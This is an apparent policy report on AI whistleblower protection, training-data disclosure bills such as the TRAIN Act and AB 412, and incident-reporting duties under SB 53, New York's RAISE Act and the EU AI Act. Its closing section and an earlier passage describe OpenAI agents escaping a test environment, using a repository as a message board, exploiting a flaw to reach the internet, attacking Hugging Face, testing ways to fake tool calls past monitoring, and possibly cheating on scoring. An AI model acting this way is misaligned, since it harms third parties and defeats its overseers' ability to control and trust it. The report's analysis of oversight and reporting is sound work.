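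In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risk and to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts. They wanted freedom to warn the public where no such channel existed, but accepted that companies could still protect their trade secrets.

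### Dangerous but legal

Most American whistleblower protections for private employees apply only if the employee suspects a violation of law. Sarbanes-Oxley may cover employees of a listed AI company, but only if their report concerns securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a violation of SEC rules, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes. The False Claims Act could apply if a developer lied to a federal customer about its cybersecurity. Neither law is much help to someone who thinks a model is unsafe but can't point to a false statement or a broken rule.

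Sayidali and colleagues base an example on a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They imagine an employee who saw the danger in advance and told a government body. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee, because running a badly contained test is not obviously illegal. New York is an exception among the states because it also protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to the public.

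One advantage of tying protection to illegality is that a judge can compare the employer's conduct with a written rule, whereas engineers may honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is. But few written rules cover a new technology, so this test works worst where insiders know much more than legislators.

The phrase "substantial and specific", which Congress has used for decades in laws protecting federal employees, provides a different filter. A complaint that a company is developing AI too quickly would probably be too vague. A report that a model had twice escaped the same test environment, and that managers planned to rerun the test without repairs, would be much more likely to qualify.

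### Protection for AI staff

California, the European Union and Congress have each drawn the line in a different place.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
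| EU AI Office's reporting tool | People with a professional link to a provider of AI models | A suspected breach of the EU's AI Act | Open since November 2025 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | A violation of federal law, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could lead to theft of the technology | A bill in Congress |

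A few months before California passed SB 53, Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protection as a key way to make AI companies more transparent. The law forbids developers to use contracts or retaliation to stop covered employees from reporting to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with authority to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send the employee who made the report monthly updates on any investigation.

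SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues reasonably criticise this threshold, since a fault that might kill ten people would not meet it. But SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so employees can report an otherwise lawful danger if the company has broken its framework by creating it. They may also be able to report it under California's general whistleblower law, which covers staff outside the safety team. How much this helps depends on how specific the company's promises are.

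The EU tool lets people send encrypted and anonymous reports in any official EU language, and the AI Office can reply without learning who they are. The office opened the tool more than eight months before August 2026, when the EU's whistleblower directive was due to start covering reports of AI Act breaches, so early users had a safe way to send a report but less certain protection if their employer identified them. The directive defines breaches to include conduct that defeats a rule's purpose, as well as illegal conduct. It can also protect someone who goes public about an imminent danger.

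Senator Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, according to the U.S. Congress's official record. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks the bill's most important feature is that it covers dangers that break no law. Employees would need only a reasonable belief in what they report, not proof, to be protected. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, adds that companies could no longer use agreements signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration.

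The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 groups urged its chairman to support it (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By early December there was no sign that either version had become law.

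### The employers' side

Companies fear false reports, and the SEC's experience shows that a few people can send an enormous number of useless ones. A standard of reasonable belief also protects employees who are honestly mistaken. But a mistaken tip to a regulator does limited damage, because trained staff can check it in private before they act. The same mistake on social media could harm a company within hours. That is a good reason to protect reports to officials more strongly than public warnings, as SB 53 and the federal bill both seem to do. The drawback is that an employee whom officials ignore has no other channel with the same protection.

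Trade secrets are a more awkward problem. Since 2016 federal law has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who describes a model's design to explain a danger that breaks no law might not qualify. An AI whistleblower law could close this gap by extending the immunity to reports of danger.

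Security is the employers' strongest concern. A copied file might help someone steal a model or get around its safeguards, and spies have reason to target a regulator's inbox. But whistleblowers don't always need to copy files. They can tell an agency which record to ask for, and the agency can then order the company to preserve it and submit it through a secure channel. Employees may also be the first to notice that a company is guarding its models badly, which is why the federal bill covers security lapses.

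The evidence of retaliation at AI companies consists mostly of individual cases. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right. The exit agreements are better evidence because their wording showed what OpenAI was asking people to give up, though nobody can count the employees who signed and kept quiet.

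## Proposals to compel disclosure of AI training records

Copyright owners who suspect that an AI company trained a model on their work seldom have an insider to confirm it, and the proof is in the company's files. The TRAIN Act would let them find out by using a subpoena that a court clerk must sign. California requires a public summary of training data, but a bill to add a right to ask about individual works failed in 2026. In lawsuits, judges have ordered OpenAI to hand over far more than any of these measures would require.

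### What the TRAIN Act would do

The US Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025) has four sponsors from both parties. Senator Peter Welch introduced the first version in November 2024. PPC Land's *Congress introduces subpoena rights for AI trained content* reported that two House members introduced a matching bill, H.R. 7209, in January 2026.

The bill calls its procedure an "administrative subpoena", though no agency takes part. It is much closer to section 512(h).

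| | Section 512(h) | TRAIN Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the requester learns | The identity of an alleged infringer | Which of the requester's works a developer used to train a model |
| What the requester files | Infringement notice, proposed subpoena, sworn declaration | Proposed subpoena, sworn declaration |
| What the requester swears | The purpose of the request and the future use of the name | Similar promises, plus a "subjective good faith belief" that the developer used the work |
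| Who issues it | The clerk of any district court, who must sign if the papers are in order | The same |
| Deadline to disclose | "Expeditiously" | "Expeditiously" |
| Subject of the record | A subscriber or user, who may never hear of it | Mainly the developer, which receives the subpoena |
| Limits on later use | Only to protect rights under US copyright law | Only to protect the owner's rights; no sharing without authorisation or consent |
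| Cost of refusing | The usual penalties for defying a subpoena | Those penalties, plus a presumption that the developer copied the work |
| Cost of misuse | Damages for some knowing falsehoods, but not for unmasking someone | Sanctions for bad faith, if the developer asks a judge |

The most important difference from section 512(h) is that an AI developer would be disclosing its own records rather than a customer's name, so it would read the demand closely. That removes the statute's worst weakness, although a firm that sold the developer a dataset would get no notice of the demand.

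The oath is also more relevant, because it covers the accusation itself. But a subjective belief need not be reasonable. An author might honestly believe the accusation because a chatbot imitates their style, and a developer could hardly prove that the author did not believe it.

The bill limits requesters to their own works but does not require them to list those works. A publisher with a large catalogue could give only its name and leave the developer to find out what it owns. The required declaration also makes this limit slightly less clear, because it describes the purpose as obtaining "the training material" used for the model without specifying whose material.

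Developers could still object under the usual subpoena rules, but the bill does not explain how this fits with a duty to disclose "expeditiously".

The confidentiality clause bars a requester from showing the records to anyone else "without proper authorization or consent", but it does not specify whose consent is needed or the consequences of a breach. Read literally, it might stop an author from showing the records to a lawyer. The promise about later use is looser than the one in section 512(h) because it refers to the owner's rights in general. It might not have stopped the manga publisher from using the information it obtained in lawsuits abroad.

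Welch's first bill, the US Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2024), had fewer safeguards. It included no confidentiality duty or sanctions, and it did not explicitly limit requests to the requester's own works. It also covered companies that only deploy a model, so a shop with a chatbot on its website could have received a subpoena about data it had never seen.

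### A novelist and a fine-tuned model

Suppose a novelist discovers that a writing assistant can continue her series with the right characters and villages. The firm that sells the assistant took a model that a larger company had released and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on 50,000 romance novels.

The firm counts as a developer because the bill treats fine-tuning as a substantial modification and the firm chose the data. The bill also covers "beneficial" owners, so the novelist can request a subpoena even if her publisher holds the copyright, as long as she still earns royalties. Once she swears to her belief, a clerk signs the subpoena and the firm has to start searching its training records.

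The smaller company must search the data it used for fine-tuning. It can't search the larger company's data, which it has probably never had, and the bill covers only works "used by the developer". The novelist might argue that the bill covers the larger company's data too, because it defines a model to include later variations by other companies, which suggests that the original and the fine-tuned version are one model. The words "used by the developer" seem the better guide, so she would be wise to subpoena the larger company too.

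If a developer has kept a novelist's books as labelled files, it can find them in minutes by searching for her name. But developers often clean their data and cut it into fragments, which can remove titles and authors' names. The developer would then have to compare the text of her books with everything in its dataset, and the bill does not require her to supply copies. The developer also has to look for "any portion" of a work, which could include a page that a fan quoted in a review.

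If the search finds 40 pages of a novelist's second novel, word for word, the firm can send her those pages or a record "sufficient to identify with certainty" the pages as hers. The name of a large book collection would not be enough unless other evidence showed that the collection contained her novel when the firm used it.

The bill is difficult to apply to a firm that deleted the data after training and kept only a supplier's invoice for 50,000 romance titles. The firm can truthfully say only that it probably copied the novelist's book, and the bill has no provision for that answer. The firm could argue that it has disclosed everything it can. If the novelist persuaded a court that this was a failure to comply, the court would presume that the firm copied her book unless it proved otherwise, which it could hardly do without the data.

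An answer of "we found nothing" would be a problem too, because the bill sets no standard for the search and nobody has to swear to the result. Such answers are hard to check even in a lawsuit. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a hearing in which Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, from a span of 17 years, as training material. The judge said the idea that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". The novelist could also ask a judge to enforce her subpoena, but she would then probably need a lawyer, which the bill was meant to make unnecessary.

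If an author gets a full answer, it proves that the firm used her book, but that may not win her a lawsuit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a staff analysis of a state bill, found only three trial court rulings on whether training without permission is fair use. Two held that it was, in cases that authors had brought against Anthropic and Meta. In the third, a judge ruled against a start-up that had used Westlaw's legal summaries to build a competing research tool.

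In *Bartz*, the case against Anthropic, the source of the books mattered more than the training. The judge held that downloading pirated copies infringed copyright whatever the company did with them later, and Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. The TRAIN Act does not require developers to disclose where they got a work, so a developer could comply fully and still leave out the fact that would help a novelist most.

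The presumption of copying is also a weak incentive to disclose, because a developer can still argue fair use. Meta did so in its case and did not dispute that the authors had a basic claim of copying. A developer with something worse to hide, such as downloads from a pirate library, might accept the presumption that it copied a book rather than disclose its records. It would still risk contempt if it defied a judge's order to comply.

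### Why creators want a cheaper route

Supporters argue that creators can't enforce their rights if they don't know somebody has infringed them. The California committee's staff wrote that, under current law, an artist has to sue a company to learn whether it trained on a specific work, and that a lawsuit against some of the world's richest companies is "simply out of the question for many artists".

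Obscure artists have the most trouble proving infringement, because an artist usually has to show that the other side had access to the work. A bestselling author can point to wide sales, but an illustrator with a few hundred followers who sees an AI-generated picture like their own can't tell whether the resemblance is a coincidence. Finding out would cost far more than the picture is worth, so a subpoena signed by a court clerk would help the illustrator more than it would help a newspaper.

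The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild have endorsed the bill, according to *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026). Chen, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, expects it to strengthen creators' position in licensing talks and perhaps lead to standard licences for training data. Developers might also benefit, since reliable confirmation that a work was not used in training could prevent a dispute.

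EFF is less convinced that creators need such help. In a letter against the California bill, Alajaji (2026) cited the many pending lawsuits as proof that copyright holders "are neither powerless nor unprotected". *Bartz* partly supports this. A group of authors sued on behalf of many others, who could expect about $3,000 each without hiring a lawyer. But the others depended on someone else discovering the piracy. In May 2026 the judge was still questioning the settlement terms, including a request for $320 million in legal fees.

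### Volume, secrets and settlement demands

The TRAIN Act sets no fee and no limit on the number of requests. In 2003, one courthouse had to reassign clerks to handle the record industry's 1,500 subpoenas, and today software could fill in the forms. Trade groups opposing California's bill objected that people own a copyright from the moment they post a comment on a web page. That bill covers only works registered or indexed with the Copyright Office and some old recordings, so the objection does not apply to it. The objection does apply to the TRAIN Act, which does not require registration.

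The amount of training data makes disclosure requests more work to answer. GPT-4, a 2023 model, was reportedly trained on about 10 trillion words. A large developer could build one search tool and use it for every request, which would lower the cost of each answer. A small firm that fine-tunes models has fewer requests over which to spread the cost of such a tool.

Contrary to what Chen writes, the bill has no clause requiring developers to keep complete, traceable records of their training data. But its presumption would make missing records risky, which would probably change what careful companies keep.

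A single answer reveals little about a company's methods, but a rival that owns pages on hundreds of websites could combine the answers to many subpoenas to work out which sites a developer had copied. Chen, who also raises trade secrets, doubts that the sanctions would prevent strategic misuse. The bill's procedure, borrowed from Rule 11(c) of the federal court rules, supports that doubt. A developer has to serve its motion for sanctions on the requester and wait 21 days before filing it. A requester who withdraws the subpoena in that time avoids sanctions, even if the developer has already disclosed something.

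Settlement demands may be a bigger danger than spying. A start-up with five employees can be as vulnerable to copyright trolls as a household. A requester can use the presumption to threaten the start-up, and fair use is a strong defence but expensive to prove.

As of November 26, 2026, the TRAIN Act was still a proposal, according to Giella. JD Supra's *Prompting Protection* noted that the bill had not advanced after going to committee. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

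The Trump administration is an obstacle to the TRAIN Act. In March the White House said it believed training on copyrighted material was lawful, and that Congress should not influence how courts decide the question. In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's defence. The act does not decide whether training is fair use, so its sponsors can say it respects the White House's position. But it would produce evidence for more lawsuits, and Chen thinks Trump might veto it.

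### What a judge ordered in *New York Times v. OpenAI*

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. A federal court in New York has since combined 16 copyright lawsuits into one proceeding, according to the National Law Review (2026). The newspapers and authors in that proceeding can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other.

OpenAI gave the Times machines on which to examine data. This kind of inspection keeps files under the developer's control, but it can lead to disputes over lost data. In 2024 the Times accused OpenAI of destroying data. OpenAI told the court that a change the Times had requested had erased the folder structure of a temporary drive, and that the Times only needed to run its searches again.

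The larger dispute concerned what ChatGPT had written for its users. Chat logs are not training records, but they could show whether the chatbot reproduces articles. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the newspaper's first demand, in May 2025, was for 1.4 billion conversations. The eventual order covered 20 million, about 1.4% of what the newspaper first demanded. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business and education customers.

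OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused and ordered it to produce the whole sample in November 2025. When OpenAI asked her to reconsider, she replied that the company had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given that it would remove identifying details and a protective order would restrict use of the logs (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he also rejected the privacy objection.

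OpenAI complied, with controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing material irrelevant to the case, but it still calls the demand an invasion of privacy. The concern is reasonable, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in raising it, because people tell chatbots things that can identify them even after a filter removes their names. Those users had nothing to do with the lawsuit and depended on OpenAI to argue for them.

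There was good reason to order disclosure of the whole sample, because the plaintiffs would otherwise have had to trust OpenAI's search for relevant chats. They also needed to see the chats in which ChatGPT did not copy articles to work out how often it did.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it had a filter to block copied text. She also gave the plaintiffs parts of the OpenAI president's private journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Stein dismissed some of the claims in August, but fair use was still unresolved in late November.

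A judge's supervision clearly didn't keep the disclosure small, but it let the court adjust the amount, hear objections and control access afterwards, none of which a clerk can do. It also took years of litigation, which a newspaper company can afford but a novelist can't. The TRAIN Act would give the novelist much narrower information at a fraction of the cost, and it would not cover anybody's chats unless a developer had trained on them.

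### California's summary and its failed right to ask

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of the data behind each generative AI system they offer to Californians. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal information, whether the developer paid for it, and when it was collected. The law covers systems released since 2022 and those that a developer has fine-tuned, so the novelist's firm would need to publish a summary.

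An author might learn from a developer's summary that the firm had bought novels from a particular supplier, but California's AB 2013 does not require a list of titles. OpenAI's summary lists broad categories, such as public material and data from partners, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. These details are of some use to a researcher comparing companies but almost none to an individual author. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, though California can probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

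AB 412 would have filled that gap. Its sponsor, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told a hearing that copyright owners have a "right to know" whether companies train on their work, in a transcript published by CalMatters. Under the last version of the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), the process would have run as follows:

1. The owner uses a form on the developer's website, proves their identity and gives registration numbers for their works.
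2. The developer searches all the datasets and records likely to contain relevant information, with methods that can recognise cropped, resized or excerpted copies.
3. Within 30 days it sends the owner a list of the works it found.
4. If it doesn't, the owner can give notice of a lawsuit, and the developer has another 30 days to put things right.
5. After that the owner can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater. Each late day is a violation, so a delay of 100 days could cost $100,000.

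AB 412 requires even less of the requester than the TRAIN Act, which requires a sworn belief, but it is clearer about almost everything else. The developer can use registration numbers to identify what to look for, and an owner could normally make only one request per model each quarter. The process involves no court order that a developer could defy and no clerk whom requests could overwhelm. However, the bill would not have stopped an owner from publishing the list.

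The software industry group BSA (2026) called the demands "often impossible to satisfy". That may be true for a developer that has deleted its data, but the bill asked only for a good-faith search of records the developer still had. Opponents also argued that federal copyright law bars a state right of this kind, partly because Congress has already created a subpoena that can be used before a lawsuit. The committee's staff thought the bill probably did not conflict with the Copyright Act's express limits on state law, but they could not predict whether a court would find that it conflicted with the Act's purpose.

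A state Senate committee held back AB 412 on August 13, 2026. The legislature's two-year session has since ended, so the bill would have to be reintroduced.

### Compelled speech

In January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal judge to block AB 2013, arguing that the law forces the company to speak and takes its trade secrets without payment, as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reported.

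The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. But under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising, the government can generally require a business to disclose plain facts about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts apply a stricter test to other compelled statements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made social media platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court held that the law was probably unconstitutional because it forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

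A dataset's size and source look more like facts than opinions. On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's training data disclosure law. He treated the summaries the law requires as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. He criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)), but he also wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). That was not enough to stop the law at this early stage, but it makes the ruling a weak endorsement of the law.

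xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, a fair question about a law with 12 open-ended topics. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and AB 2013 remains in force. The Knight Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, supports a relaxed test for accurate information about products in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' fears that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger disclosure laws well beyond training data.

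The TRAIN Act would be easier to defend on this point because it would require a company to give existing records to one person, not to write a statement for the public. Litigants and agencies have long been able to demand such records. AB 412 falls somewhere between the two because the developer would have had to write a private, factual list.

### Trade secrets as property

The government must pay for private property that it takes, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as such property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to sell pesticides. For some years the law had guaranteed that such data would stay confidential, and the Court ruled that disclosing data submitted in that period could be a taking. Disclosing data that Monsanto submitted after Congress changed the terms was not a taking, because the company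 knew the new terms and chose to submit anyway.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit considered a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish. The court held that the law would take the companies' trade secrets without compensation. In return for disclosure, the companies got only permission to keep selling a legal product.

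*Reilly* is the better precedent for xAI, which also faces publication as a condition of doing business. California replies that xAI has not identified a specific secret that a high-level summary would reveal. That reply would be less convincing if the state demanded much more detail. California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from their public safety disclosures, a safety valve that the Institute for Law & AI says AB 2013 lacks.

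An owner who uses the TRAIN Act would receive information only about their own works and would have to keep it private, so a developer would stand to lose much less than the tobacco companies did. The act's weak point is its timing, because it would take effect on the day it became law and has no exception for existing models, whose developers had no warning of these terms when they assembled their data.

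### Can Congress give this job to clerks?

The last constitutional question is whether a court clerk may sign a subpoena when no lawsuit is pending. The TRAIN Act would allow this, as section 512(h) does, and it troubled two of the three judges in *Charter*.

The older laws that the dissenting judge cited would be weak support for the TRAIN Act. Those on election disputes, patent contests and railway arbitration all serve a proceeding already under way somewhere, but the TRAIN Act doesn't require one. Her better argument is that a clerk who only checks paperwork isn't judging anything.

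The courts in *Verizon* and *Charter* could leave the question open because the providers won on other grounds. A developer that trained on someone's books could not rely on those grounds under the TRAIN Act, so if a large AI company raised the objection, a court would probably have to rule on it.

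## Who can obtain AI incident and safety records today

Regulators, reporters and injured people want to know what a model did after it was trained and how the company responded, whereas copyright owners want to know what it was trained on. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report serious AI incidents to officials. But the public can see little of what officials receive, and the laws define serious incidents so narrowly that the best-known AI incidents of 2026 may not have been reportable.

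### California's confidential reports

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody accesses, alters or copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or bodily injury.
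- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Under the rule on weights, the theft of a frontier model, even by spies, would not alone be reportable if nobody was hurt. The whistleblower part of the same law uses a wider definition that also counts property damage. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), late amendments limited some categories to actual harm.

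A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the developer to attach logs. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

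SB 53 exempts the incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblower reports from public records requests, and the exemption was still in the California Legislature's codified text in May 2026. The stated reason is that publication could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason for secrecy while engineers are still repairing a flaw, but the exemption has no end date, and the office has no duty to release the harmless parts of a report.

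From January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. Because there are few frontier developers, the report may have to be vague to keep them anonymous. Companies must also publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. They can remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is a better rule than the blanket exemption because readers can see that something is missing.

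### New York's 72 hours

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it to match California's law. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's reporting duty therefore did not apply to any of the 2026 incidents.

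The amended act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but sets a much shorter reporting deadline. Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes this as a win for legislators, because Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and would have required a report only once an incident had definitely happened. The reasonable-belief standard makes it harder for a company to delay its report by prolonging its investigation.

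Reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The state exempts them from its freedom of information law, including copies that the office sends to other government bodies. The act does not require the office to publish individual reports. From 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly anonymised summary, along with anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

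New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, an Assembly version of the amendments. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no fine under either act if they don't, because the penalties apply only to large developers.

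Both states can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California would not, so its officials might not receive the reports. Federal reporting could still help people who request records, because a report in a federal agency's files would fall under FOIA and a state exemption would not bind that agency.

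### Europe's two duties

The EU's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in certain sensitive areas or regulated products, and for the most powerful general-purpose models.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These include a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues list deadlines of two days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system for the national authorities that police product safety.

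The EU amended the act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the amendment, a company that makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it must normally report to the Commission's AI Office instead. The AI Office then passes the relevant information to the country where the company or its legal representative is based.

It is less clear when the Article 73 duty takes effect in practice. The European Commission had said it would apply from August 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* shows that the amendments postponed a different part of the act. But that part contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, which now start on December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Until then, a provider could plausibly argue that it has no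 high-risk system to report on.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, which makes it the EU duty most relevant to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The European Union's *Article 78* requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information they obtain. Under *Recital 167*, confidentiality should also protect security interests and legal proceedings. Unlike the two American exemptions, these provisions do not remove incident reports from public access law altogether. People in the EU can still ask the European Commission for documents, but it can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless the public interest in disclosure is stronger.

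Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 of the EU AI Act favours companies too much, because authorities can seek only what is "strictly necessary" while a company can claim a trade secret with very little proof. The post appeared before most of the act applied, so this was a prediction about how officials would behave. The 2026 amendments give the AI Office some means of resisting such claims. It can ask a company for information informally, with fines for misleading answers, or issue a binding decision that the company can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice. A member of the public can prompt either step by complaining, but this does not entitle them to the records.

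### What each law gives to outsiders

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Powerful general-purpose models: since August 2025. High-risk systems: probably not in practice before December 2027 |
| What is reportable | Injury from loss of control or tampering with weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; major infrastructure disruption; breaches of fundamental rights law |
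| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | General-purpose models: without undue delay. High-risk systems: 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office or a national authority |
| What comes out | Company safety frameworks and model reports; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | The same, with the yearly summary from 2028 | No general duty to publish incident reports |
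| Can a journalist or researcher get the rest? | No | No | They can ask, but officials have broad grounds to refuse |
| Can an injured person? | Not from the state, but possibly from the company in a lawsuit | The same | They can complain to the authorities; access to company records depends on national courts |

Unlike a journalist, an injured person can sue the developer and demand the company's own copy of an incident report, along with logs that the state never received. This is possible because the American exemptions cover only the copies that the state holds, and neither act makes a report privileged in court, whereas federal law does privilege some hospital safety records. But the person first has to know that an AI incident caused their injury, and they cannot learn that from a confidential report.

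### The break-in at Hugging Face

*Deviant Machines*, by Georgetown University researchers Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), analysed 18 incidents that became public by the end of September 2026. The largest was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

The agents were supposed to use an internal software repository to install programs. On May 12 one of them left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others began using the repository as a message board, and from May 26 they exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed problematic behaviour in late May, but the company did not respond adequately. In July about 700 agents took part in an attack that gave them control of parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI linked the break-in to the agents on July 20 and disclosed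 this the next day.

Although this was a serious attack on another company, it is doubtful that California's law required OpenAI to report it. There is no public sign that anyone was injured or that the damage approached $1 billion, so only the deception category plausibly applies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that agents had tested ways to fake their tool calls (the commands they send to other software) in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI could argue that this was not an attempt to escape its monitoring, or that it did not materially increase catastrophic risk. OpenAI makes the first decision about whether the incident must be reported, and if it did file a report, nobody outside government could request it.

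The EU's duty for general-purpose models is also a poor fit, because an internal research model carried out most of the attack and the AI Act largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market.

Outsiders still learned a great deal, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR all published accounts. The three organizations disagree about why the agents did it. Hugging Face thought an agent was looking for test answers so it could cheat. METR found that agents most often joined out of curiosity about the scoring system. OpenAI said most agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed the scoring system also checked their method. The underlying transcripts might help readers choose between these explanations, but a short incident report would not.

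Voluntary disclosure worked fairly well here, but OpenAI had little choice once its victim had gone public. A developer whose agents misbehave entirely on its own computers is under much less pressure to disclose it.

### OpenAI's other cases

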